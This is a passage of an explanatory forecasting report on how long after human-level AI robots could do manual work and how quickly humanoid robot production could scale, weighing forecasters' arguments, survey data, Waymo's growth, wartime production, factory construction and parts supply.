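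Industrial growth could also shorten the gap between an Automated Coder and TED-AI. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and both Lifland and Halstead adjust for this by hand. Halstead thinks such automation would make a gap of more than five years quite unlikely. According to the AI Futures Project, each simulation in Halstead's version caps the gap at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, chosen at random. A quarter of the simulations also have a minimum gap of six months, to allow for research steps that the model omits.

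A date for superintelligence may therefore already include some automation of industry, and so overlap with the build-out lag.

### One lag, several calendar dates

Suppose a forecaster expects capable robots "two years after AGI" and that an Automated Coder arrives in January 2028. The other dates below are invented. On the slow path, superintelligence comes four years after the Automated Coder. Lifland gave a 40% chance that this gap would be longer than three years. On the fast path, superintelligence comes nine months after the Automated Coder.

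| Milestone taken as AGI | Its date on the slow path | Capable robots | Its date on the fast path | Capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | January 2028 | January 2030 | January 2028 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | January 2029 | January 2031 | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| TED-AI | January 2030 | January 2032 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Superintelligence | January 2032 | January 2034 | October 2028 | October 2030 |

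On the slow path, the milestones that "AGI" can refer to arrive four years apart. On the fast path they arrive only nine months apart, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when the first one will arrive. A precise definition of "AGI" therefore matters more to someone who expects slower progress than to someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly.

Forecasters can also quote different lags while agreeing on when robots will arrive, because they count from different milestones. If capable robots arrive in January 2032 on the slow path, the lag is four years from the Automated Coder, two years from TED-AI and zero from superintelligence.

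Combining one forecaster's milestone date with another's lag is therefore risky. For example, adding two years to Legg's date for Minimal AGI would give a better-than-even chance of capable robots before 2030. But if the forecaster who gave the two-year lag counts from when AI can do every remote job, as Binder does, the total would leave out the time needed to get from Minimal AGI to that point.

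## How long after human-level AI robots could do manual work

Binder thinks robots could do most manual work in industry soon after AI reaches human level, but Lee expects them to need decades longer. Few forecasters have directly estimated this wait, called the capability lag. Most published figures cover a longer period, which ends when robots have become very numerous or when industry no longer needs people. The longest, 69 years, comes from Korzekwa and colleagues' October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It is the gap between the survey's dates for two descriptions of full automation.

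| Forecaster and date | Starting point | End point | Years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, August 2026 | AI can do every remote job | Robots do industry's physical work | Short; no figure | AI with those skills can also control machines |
| Davidson and Hadshar, May 2025 | AI automates cognitive work | Robots beat the best manual workers at every task | No figure | Physical data is expensive and robot technology improves more slowly |
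| Cotra, 2026 | AI beats top experts at any remote task | AI can sustain itself without people | About 3 to 6, implied | Robots lack good brains more than good bodies |
| Lee, 2026 | A working humanoid with human abilities | 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots | 10 to 20 | Factories, costs and repairs |
| Lee, 2026 | The present | AI can sustain itself without people | 50 (median) | Hands, durability and unwritten know-how |
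| Erdil, November 2026 | The present | Full automation | About 13 (median of 2040) | Doubts that AI research will speed itself up enormously |
| Korzekwa and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines can beat people at every task | Machines can beat people in every occupation | 69 | Probably the wording of the questions |

Cotra's figure combines two of her forecasts. She told Rob Wiblin that she expected AI to surpass the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. She told Lee that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, or by about 2036. Self-sufficiency is a late milestone, so robots able to do most industrial work would presumably arrive sooner.

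### The case for a short lag

Binder thinks an AI system that could do every remote job could also operate machinery as soon as someone connected it to some, because remote jobs already require the necessary skills. Mechanical engineers and animators have to reason about space and predict how objects will move, and doing every remote job would also take real-time control and continual learning.

If AGI must be able to do every remote job, this is close to true by definition, because people already fly drones and steer submersibles from a distance. But that milestone would take longer to reach than one based on office work alone. An AI could meet the office-work standard without being able to catch a slipping part in a fraction of a second, and the time it needed to learn that would count towards the lag.

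Current systems partly support Binder's view. Large language models can run robot arms and fly drones. Developers have also trained AI on recordings of people operating robots remotely, and these systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Speed is still a weakness. According to Patel, Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky says humanoids remain experimental for reasons that include limited speed, high cost, high energy use and immature dexterity.

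Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines did much more varied work when a human operator controlled them. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people have used remote-controlled machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery.

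These examples show that existing machines can do skilled work when they are controlled well. They are weaker evidence that the machines could replace factory workers, because they come from jobs in which speed and cost mattered less than keeping people out of danger or reaching places people could not. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only when a person couldn't be there. One reason is that someone still had to pay the operator, and AI would remove most of that cost. If remote work is also slower than work by hand, AI control would not necessarily make it faster. Still, a robot working around the clock at a third of human speed would do as much in a day as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

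On dexterity, Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Many of these people also have a natural hand, so the comparison is a little generous to robots. But intelligence can clearly make up for a crude gripper, and factories could also adapt the work to the machine, for example by mounting a tool directly on a robotic arm. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, even if the machines they operate needed bigger knobs.

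Binder also expects some tasks to resist automation, but not to delay growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. Lee objects that the remaining tasks would be spread across many places. A mine in Chile that needed a person for 1% of its work would need that person in Chile. This would make the remaining workers less productive than Binder's arithmetic implies, but it would matter most near complete automation, and robots could do most industrial work well before then.

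### The case for a long lag

Lee's main evidence is that robots which work well can still spread slowly. Six years before the exchange with Cotra, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. The robots worked, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Because the hardware needed no breakthrough, Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

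Humanoids have further to go. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't collect the touch data to train a robot because they lack sensors that can record what a hand feels. She adds the common reply that robots may not need to copy human senses. Self-driving cars make up for imperfect vision with lidar and radar, and a robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared.

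Lee considers durability even more important. A human body can work for decades, while an early humanoid might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week, the robot is useless to a business however good its software is.

Binder's examples don't answer this objection, because a nuclear laboratory can afford to keep a repair crew for its manipulators. He expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars if it is produced in the same volumes as cars, and the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500. But a low price doesn't help much if the robot needs replacing every few months.

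Cotra replies that poor control is a bigger problem than poor hardware. Buyers have little use for today's humanoids because the machines can't yet do much. If AI learned to control them well, many useful robots would exist almost at once. Binder makes the same argument, but Cotra is less certain about the hardware. She wants to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether engineers lack the knowledge or only the incentive.

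Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks restarting the chip factories might take decades if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of work because automating it would be profitable, and thinks a very capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Lee's example is about whether AI could survive without people. In an ordinary industrial expansion, experts would still be there to teach the AI, so the delay should be much shorter.

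Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion robots in use. Most of that period is therefore build-out lag. He doesn't estimate the capability lag, which is the time needed to produce the prototype, but he thinks today's humanoids are nowhere close.

Even a 20-year timeline would involve rapid growth in robot production. Cotra describes a case in which makers build 1,000 fully capable robots in one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. At that rate, they would have built 100 million after 17 years and a billion after 20. Starting from 2025's production of about 16,000 humanoids, the same yearly doubling would take 13 years to reach 100 million and 16 to reach a billion. Cotra and Lee agree that a clear production trend would be worth extrapolating, but disagree about whether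 today's humanoids are good enough for the trend to have started.

### Slower progress and scarce data

Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to lag behind AI, though they don't say by how many years. They estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Over four years, better chips and algorithms together would make AI at least 64 times as efficient, while robots would become 2 to 16 times as efficient.

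These are rough figures for past progress, and the two kinds of efficiency aren't directly comparable. AGI might also speed up robotics research, although engineers would still have to build and test the machines. Davidson and Hadshar's other reason is that robots take longer to copy than software. That would slow the build-out of robots but wouldn't delay the first capable one.

Training data is the most concrete obstacle to that first robot. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* reports that Meta trained a Llama language model on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, while the largest robot datasets contain about a million episodes at most. An episode is a complete record of what a robot saw and did during one task. Developers can take text from the internet, but they usually have to collect robot data by having people operate the machines.

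An episode contains much more information than a token, so comparing the raw counts overstates the shortage. Even so, a million episodes isn't much experience. If they averaged 30 seconds each, they would total about 8,300 hours, less than a year and a half of one person's waking life.

Simulation is cheaper, but according to Stanford University's review, simulated environments often miss the complexity of real ones and favour situations that their designers prepared for. A large fleet of working robots would collect data far faster. On the same assumption about episode length, 10,000 robots could record 8,300 hours in 50 minutes, though much of the data would be repetitive. But companies are unlikely to deploy that many robots until there is enough data to make them useful.

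Human-level AI could break this circle if it learned as efficiently as people, who can pick up a new factory task without watching a million examples. According to Patel, Kokotajlo says in the debate with Erdil that AI will stop learning so inefficiently from data fairly quickly once AI research is fully automated. The data shortage is therefore a stronger reason to expect slow progress before AGI than after it. The shortage would still lengthen the lag if the first system to count as AGI had needed enormous amounts of text and practice to become good at office work, and needed just as much experience to learn manual work.

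Robot makers' announcements don't show when the lag would end, because a robot can enter production long before it can do most factory jobs. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, was in early production in November 2026, according to *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026). Stanford's review adapts a chart by Agility Robotics that ranks jobs by the dexterity and safety they require but gives no years. According to the review, some current humanoids are ready for inspection and simple assembly, and are close to being able to work near trained staff. Work among the general public, such as caring for older people, is much further off. That delay matters little for industrial growth, which depends on construction, machining and assembly.

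### Driverless cars as a test case

Driverless cars show how long a machine can take to spread after it works. In October 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began offering the public rides in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Six years later it had about 4,000 vehicles (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

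Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. That was 50% more than a year earlier, a rate that doubles ridership every 20 months. Remote staff still assisted the cars about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the total amount of help rose with the total miles driven.

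The company now plans to grow much faster, to 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A fivefold increase in 14 months would mean doubling the fleet every six months. DiMauro reports that Waymo will pay for the expansion partly with $5 billion of new debt. Expansion is already expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

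Besides technology, demand may have limited growth. Waymo's cars drove nearly 48% of their California miles without a passenger that quarter, up from 41% in the previous quarter. One of Hubbard's possible explanations is that the fleet grew faster than demand. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months, and ridership fell over the same summer.

Google began developing driverless cars in 2009 and first offered the public a driverless service in 2020. Much of that time went into software, which Cotra thinks was the main constraint on cars, as it is on humanoids. If human-level AI already existed, robots might not need most of those 11 years. The six years after 2020 are a better guide to what happens once the machine works, although Waymo was still improving its software then.

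Driverless cars had advantages that humanoids lack. The car industry already knew how to mass-produce and repair cars, and a taxi doesn't have to handle objects. But a taxi has to share the road with the public, while a factory robot can work behind a fence. Waymo's experience supports Lee's view that a working prototype doesn't quickly become a large fleet. It doesn't show that growth must stay slow, because Waymo's plan for 2027 involves much faster growth than the yearly doubling that would meet Lee's timetable for robots.

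### Dates for full automation

Surveys of AI researchers appear to show a far longer lag than any of these cases. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, which included questions about high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor. The survey defined the first as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second meant that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the answers with those from two later surveys.

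| Survey | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap | 10% chance: every task | 10% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |

The gap is probably not a real lag. Researchers seem to have given much later dates when they thought about whole occupations. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the definition of high-level machine intelligence doesn't exclude physical work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later dates by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey asked when it would be feasible to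 build the machines, whether or not anyone used them.

Their answers also depended on how the survey asked for a date. Some researchers estimated the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year, while others named the year by which the milestone would have a given chance of being reached. The first group gave later forecasts. The surveys are therefore useful as a history of opinion, but they don't justify adding the 69 years to anyone's AGI date.

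A newer survey avoids the contradiction by defining AGI only by non-physical tasks, so it doesn't estimate how much later robots could do manual work. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and named 2050 as the likely year if that happens. The forecast may also be out of date. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed in May.

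Erdil's forecast has changed more than the evidence on robots alone would explain. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected AI to need about another 30 years to do everything people can do remotely. *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast* attributes his caution partly to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many routine physical tasks are harder for machines than specialised skills such as mathematics. By November 2026, his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

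Patel's summary doesn't specify whether Erdil's "full automation" includes manual work. If it does, the years to 2040 include both the time until AGI and the lag after it. Erdil would then be much closer to Cotra, who expects self-sufficient AI by about 2036, than to Lee, whose median for the same milestone is in the mid-2070s.

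## How fast robot production could rise

A working robot changes total output very little until manufacturers can make it by the million. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoids took off at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, up from about 16,000 in 2025.

Other forecasts are far higher. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that converted car factories might be producing about a billion robots a year in under five years. Kokotajlo replied that with superintelligence in charge, production could reach that rate within about one year. They disagree mainly about whether existing factories could make a robot's precision parts and how much time better management would save.

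### Current output

Denain and Rivière start from production in 2025 and its trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

They trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one because quadrupeds already have paying uses in inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers sell them for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, with the cheapest at about $1,600. Robotic arms are a much older product, but after levelling off for a long time, their output rose again in the 2010s as Chinese manufacturing expanded.

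Newer statistics raise the figure for robot arms slightly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports in its *Press Releases* (2026) that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, an increase of 11%. A year earlier, the IFR had forecast 575,000. If output grew 11% a year, it would double in a little under seven years.

Market researchers disagree much more about humanoid shipments. The research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 for 2025 (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026), while IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. The gap is wider for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a world total of just over 22,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese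 industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone.

Different definitions of "humanoid" probably explain some of this. The G2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot, has a humanoid torso on a wheeled base. Unitree excludes wheeled models from its total of about 18,000 humanoids built by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

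Counterpoint's figures are the most useful for measuring growth, because they cover both 2025 and 2026 and their 2025 count of 16,000 matches Denain and Rivière's. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's latest count of more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure and equivalent to doubling about every seven months. Doubling every six months would have produced 64,000, so growth would have slowed a little.

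Production at AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, has stopped accelerating. The company had built about 5,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, 10,000 by March 2026 and 15,000 roughly three months later, according to Robotics Insider (2026). The total reached 20,000 in September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so AgiBot has been making about 5,000 a quarter. In July the company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots during 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), but at its recent pace it would make about half the lower figure. Other makers have supplied most of the industry's recent growth.

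As in 2025, few of these machines do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third quarter's growth, according to DIGITIMES.

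### What wartime industries achieved

A robot that could do most manual work would cause a demand shock, meaning a sudden, large and lasting rise in demand. To gauge what might follow, Denain and Rivière looked at industries that war had forced to expand quickly. They compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

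| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.80 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
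| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped production, for example, now grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. A shock would raise that to between 3.2 and 5.1, so production would double every five to seven months. Their own range for quadrupeds is slightly wider, at five to eight months, and they give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for drones, arms and wheeled robots.

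For humanoids, they first assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when production would be about 200,000 a year. That starting point looks reasonable given the figures for 2026. The third quarter's shipments are equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every 10 months from there would reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

Output that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The shock would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. At those rates, annual production would rise in three years from 200,000 humanoids to between 9 and 34 million, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million.

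This range leaves out the two most extreme cases in the table, drones and synthetic rubber. The same calculation gives about 5 million humanoids a year with the acceleration seen in drones, and more than 300 million with that seen in synthetic rubber. There are reasons to exclude both. The drone figure covers the whole world, and production probably rose much faster in Ukraine. American synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, which makes a large growth factor easier to achieve, and the industry still took four years to build. But with only six cases, the forecast depends heavily on which ones are considered comparable.

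It is also unclear whether wartime production is too generous a comparison. Wartime governments could order car companies to make tanks, and no robot maker has that power. But the market for machines that can do most manual work could be far larger than for any of these products, which would give companies a stronger reason to solve production problems quickly.

### Building the factories

Denain and Rivière also estimate how long it would take to build factories and obtain parts, because wartime growth rates don't show what would hold robot makers back. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think that, with unlimited money, a Chinese robot factory would take six to nine months to build, while a new one in the West would usually take two years or more.

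Western companies could save time by converting car plants to make robots. Denain and Rivière allow 6 to 10 months for a conversion. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

Early in 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla would stop making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, and use the space for its Optimus humanoid robot. The first production-quality robots came off the line in October, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. That was roughly nine months after the announcement, which is within Denain and Rivière's estimated range.

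Full production will take much longer. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year and that Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. 易 adds that Optimus has about 10,000 parts, that the hands are the hardest to make, and that Tesla has not disclosed how many robots it is producing. Even if everything goes to plan, the time from announcement to full output will be close to two years. A forecast that assumes a new factory reaches full output after nine months would therefore be too fast, at least for a product its maker is still redesigning.

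Tesla is also building a much larger plant in Texas. Construction began in late March, and most of the main steel structure was up by September, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou 2026). In the long term, Tesla plans to make 10 million robots a year there, which is as many as Denain and Rivière think the whole world could plausibly make by the end of 2030.

Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space needed for such numbers from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory. At 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, RoboFab would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a typical car plant. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet.

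RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids would take at least 12 times as much space. Most of the difference could be unused capacity, since there is little demand for humanoids today. But nobody has yet shown that a humanoid factory can match a car factory's output per square foot.

### Obtaining the parts

A factory also needs parts, and Denain and Rivière expect the scarcest to be reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

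The humanoid in their calculation uses six planetary reducers, which suit weight-bearing joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal reducers, which are often used in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025, but only half of what Tesla's Fremont line is meant to produce by itself.

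Other parts would run short later. The table shows how many humanoids a year the current supply of each part could support if no other industry used it, and how much that supply would have to grow to support 10 million a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year at current supply | Increase needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 of each | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers (for wrists and fingers) | 1 million | 10 times |
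| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

Reducers are therefore only the tightest of several limits. Ending the reducer shortage would raise the limit to about a million humanoids a year, and then to 1.25 million, before sensors became scarce. Denain and Rivière warn that these figures are probably too low, because suppliers publish little about what they make. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring shouldn't limit production, since they are already made in enormous quantities.

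Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. After a shock, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, which is far less precision than computer chips need, and suppliers can make them without clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily, and they can improve designs quickly because they work close to the robot makers.

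A thirtyfold increase over three years would mean slightly more than tripling output every year. American tank production grew faster than that in the Second World War, and fighter-plane production grew nearly as fast. Denain and Rivière's limit assumes a fairly simple robot and would be lower for one with more complex hands.

### Why the two estimates for 2030 differ

The wartime comparison gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. After looking at factories and parts, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

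Most of the gap comes from when fast growth begins in each calculation. In the wartime calculation, growth speeds up as soon as the shock arrives and stays fast for three full years. In the calculation based on factories and parts, much of 2028 is construction time, which leaves about two years of rapid production.

With that delay added, the wartime calculation nearly matches the range that reducer supply would allow. If production grows at its old rate during 2028, from 200,000 to about 500,000 humanoids a year, and at the faster wartime rates in 2029 and 2030, it would reach 6 to 15 million a year. If it didn't grow at all in 2028, it would reach 2.5 to 6 million.

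Subtracting a whole year may be too cautious, because wartime companies' growth rates may already include some of the delay from converting their factories. But Tesla's experience in Fremont suggests that installing working machines in a new factory and ramping up production can take more than a year. The lower estimate is safer for a shock at the end of 2027. If the shock came later, suppliers would have had more time to expand beforehand.

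Quadrupeds are easier to make because they need fewer small precision reducers. Denain and Rivière give 8 to 15 million a year as their central estimate for the end of 2030, and consider 2 to 5 million clearly achievable. Drones depend least on specialised factories. Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable and 300 to 500 million ambitious, while a billion would need a huge expansion in propeller output.

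### How long 10 million a year would take

Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million is a 625-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings. That would take 4.6 years if production doubled every six months and 9.3 years if it doubled every twelve. Starting from about 54,000 in 2026 would take nearly two fewer doublings.

| Doubling time | From 16,000 to 10 million a year | From 54,000 to 10 million a year | From 54,000 to a billion a year |
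|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 years | 3.8 years | 7.1 years |
| 9 months | 7.0 years | 5.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 12 months | 9.3 years | 7.5 years | 14.2 years |

To reach 10 million, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, by the end of 2030, humanoid production would have to keep doubling about every seven months, which is roughly its pace in 2026. The industry is tiny now, and without a demand shock it would be unlikely to sustain that pace until it was almost 200 times larger.

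### What robot labour and better management could add

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people design, manage and staff the factories. They don't model robots building more robots or superintelligent AI directing the work. They expect robot labour to shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production.

That order makes sense, because even factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need only a modest human workforce. Robot workers would help more at parts suppliers, in mines and on building sites, and would become essential once production grew beyond what human workers could support. Before then, production would be limited by the supply of finished factories and precision parts.

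Better management could help sooner. According to Owens, Musk attributes the slow start at Fremont partly to working through different production designs. An AI system that found a good design on its first attempt could save months. It could also identify scarce parts early, order the machine tools to make them, and redesign the robot to need fewer scarce parts. It would save less time on pouring concrete or waiting for a supplier to build a new machine. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of a two-year ramp-up is problem-solving and how much is unavoidable physical work. Denain and Rivière don't try to separate the two.

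### Converting the car industry

Todd reaches a much larger number by starting from the size of the car industry. He first argues that the world could want a billion humanoid robots a year if they became cheap enough. A humanoid cost about $100,000 when he wrote. If every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar power, a thousandfold increase in production would bring it down to about $10,000. Such a robot might eventually work for less than a dollar an hour.

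His estimate of supply has three steps:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total.
2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same mass would make about 1.7 billion robots.
3. If conversion wastes half the capacity, about 840 million remain, which Todd rounds to a billion.

Mass is a poor measure of what a factory can make, even though the arithmetic is correct. Much of a car's weight is in large, simple pieces such as body panels, glass and wheels. A humanoid has far less material but many more precise moving joints, and a press that stamps car doors can't cut gears for a robot's elbow. Much of a car factory's equipment would therefore be unsuitable for making robots, though its buildings, power supply, trained workers and some of its suppliers would still be useful.

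An estimate based on floor space is much lower. The world's car plants now make 90 million cars a year. If all of them were converted to make humanoids and could match Denain and Rivière's 0.09 robots per square foot, they would produce about 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. Robots are smaller than cars, so a well-designed plant might produce more in the same space, but it would need to produce more than ten times as much to match Todd's figure.

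Parts are an even bigger problem. A billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times the current supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers. At 2 kWh per robot, they would also need 2 billion kWh of batteries, as much as Denain and Rivière estimate the world now makes in a year. Todd recognises that an input such as a particular sensor could become the bottleneck, and asks readers who know about manufacturing for better information.

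One reader replied that the assembly plant is rarely the constraint, because a big car factory depends on several layers of suppliers that can fill a region. The reader compared humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which can cost millions of dollars, and guessed that scaling up would take 20 years. The point about suppliers is sound, but the comparison is overstated. The low price of Unitree's humanoid suggests useful robots may not need anything like the precision of chip-making equipment.

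Todd's five-year timescale also requires faster growth than wartime industry achieved. He starts from 10,000 robots a year, so output would have to grow tenfold every year to reach a billion a year in five years. At 4.65, the highest annual growth factor in Denain and Rivière's table, it would take seven and a half years. At the growth rate of American fighter plane production, it would take about 11. Todd says it could take 17 years if output doubled every year and companies couldn't use car factories.

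Todd's calculation still shows that the world already processes enough material for robots on this scale. But whether the world could turn that material into robots within five years would depend on how fast the makers of gears, sensors and machine tools could grow, and car production is a poor guide to that.

### Production under superintelligence

Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. In reply, Kokotajlo imagines giving a superintelligent AI two decades of data from Tesla, Ford, SpaceX and other manufacturers, along with the designs of today's humanoid robots. Within a week it might produce a plan for refitting existing factories. The refit might take six months and bring production to a million robots a year. Kokotajlo expects output to reach about a billion a year within roughly a year of superintelligence, and thinks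 it could easily happen faster.

Kokotajlo compares SpaceX with its rival Blue Origin, which he thinks has moved about five times more slowly. Both companies face the same physics and can hire from the same workforce, so the difference suggests that good management can overcome many apparent bottlenecks. He expects a superintelligence to surpass the best human managers by at least as much as those managers surpass their competitors.

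Kokotajlo's estimate that people would need five years without superintelligence assumes tenfold growth every year, as Todd's estimate does. A fivefold speedup would cut those five years to one. If robot production without superintelligence instead grew as fast as American fighter plane production did, the same speedup would take it from 16,000 to a billion in about two years. That would still be very fast, and it assumes that every stage of the work, including construction, speeds up equally.

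The second half of Kokotajlo's year is harder to justify than the first. Refitted car plants could provide the space for the hundredfold increase from 10,000 robots to a million. But the next six months would take the total from a million to a billion, a thousandfold increase, and Denain and Rivière think six months is about the shortest time in which anyone could build a single factory. That growth would require much faster construction, robots that copy themselves in weeks, or an entirely new way of making things. Kokotajlo takes such possibilities seriously, including nanotechnology, and doubts that anyone can put an upper limit on the speed of production after superintelligence. His estimate therefore depends as much on what superintelligence could invent as on how quickly companies could convert factories.

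## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

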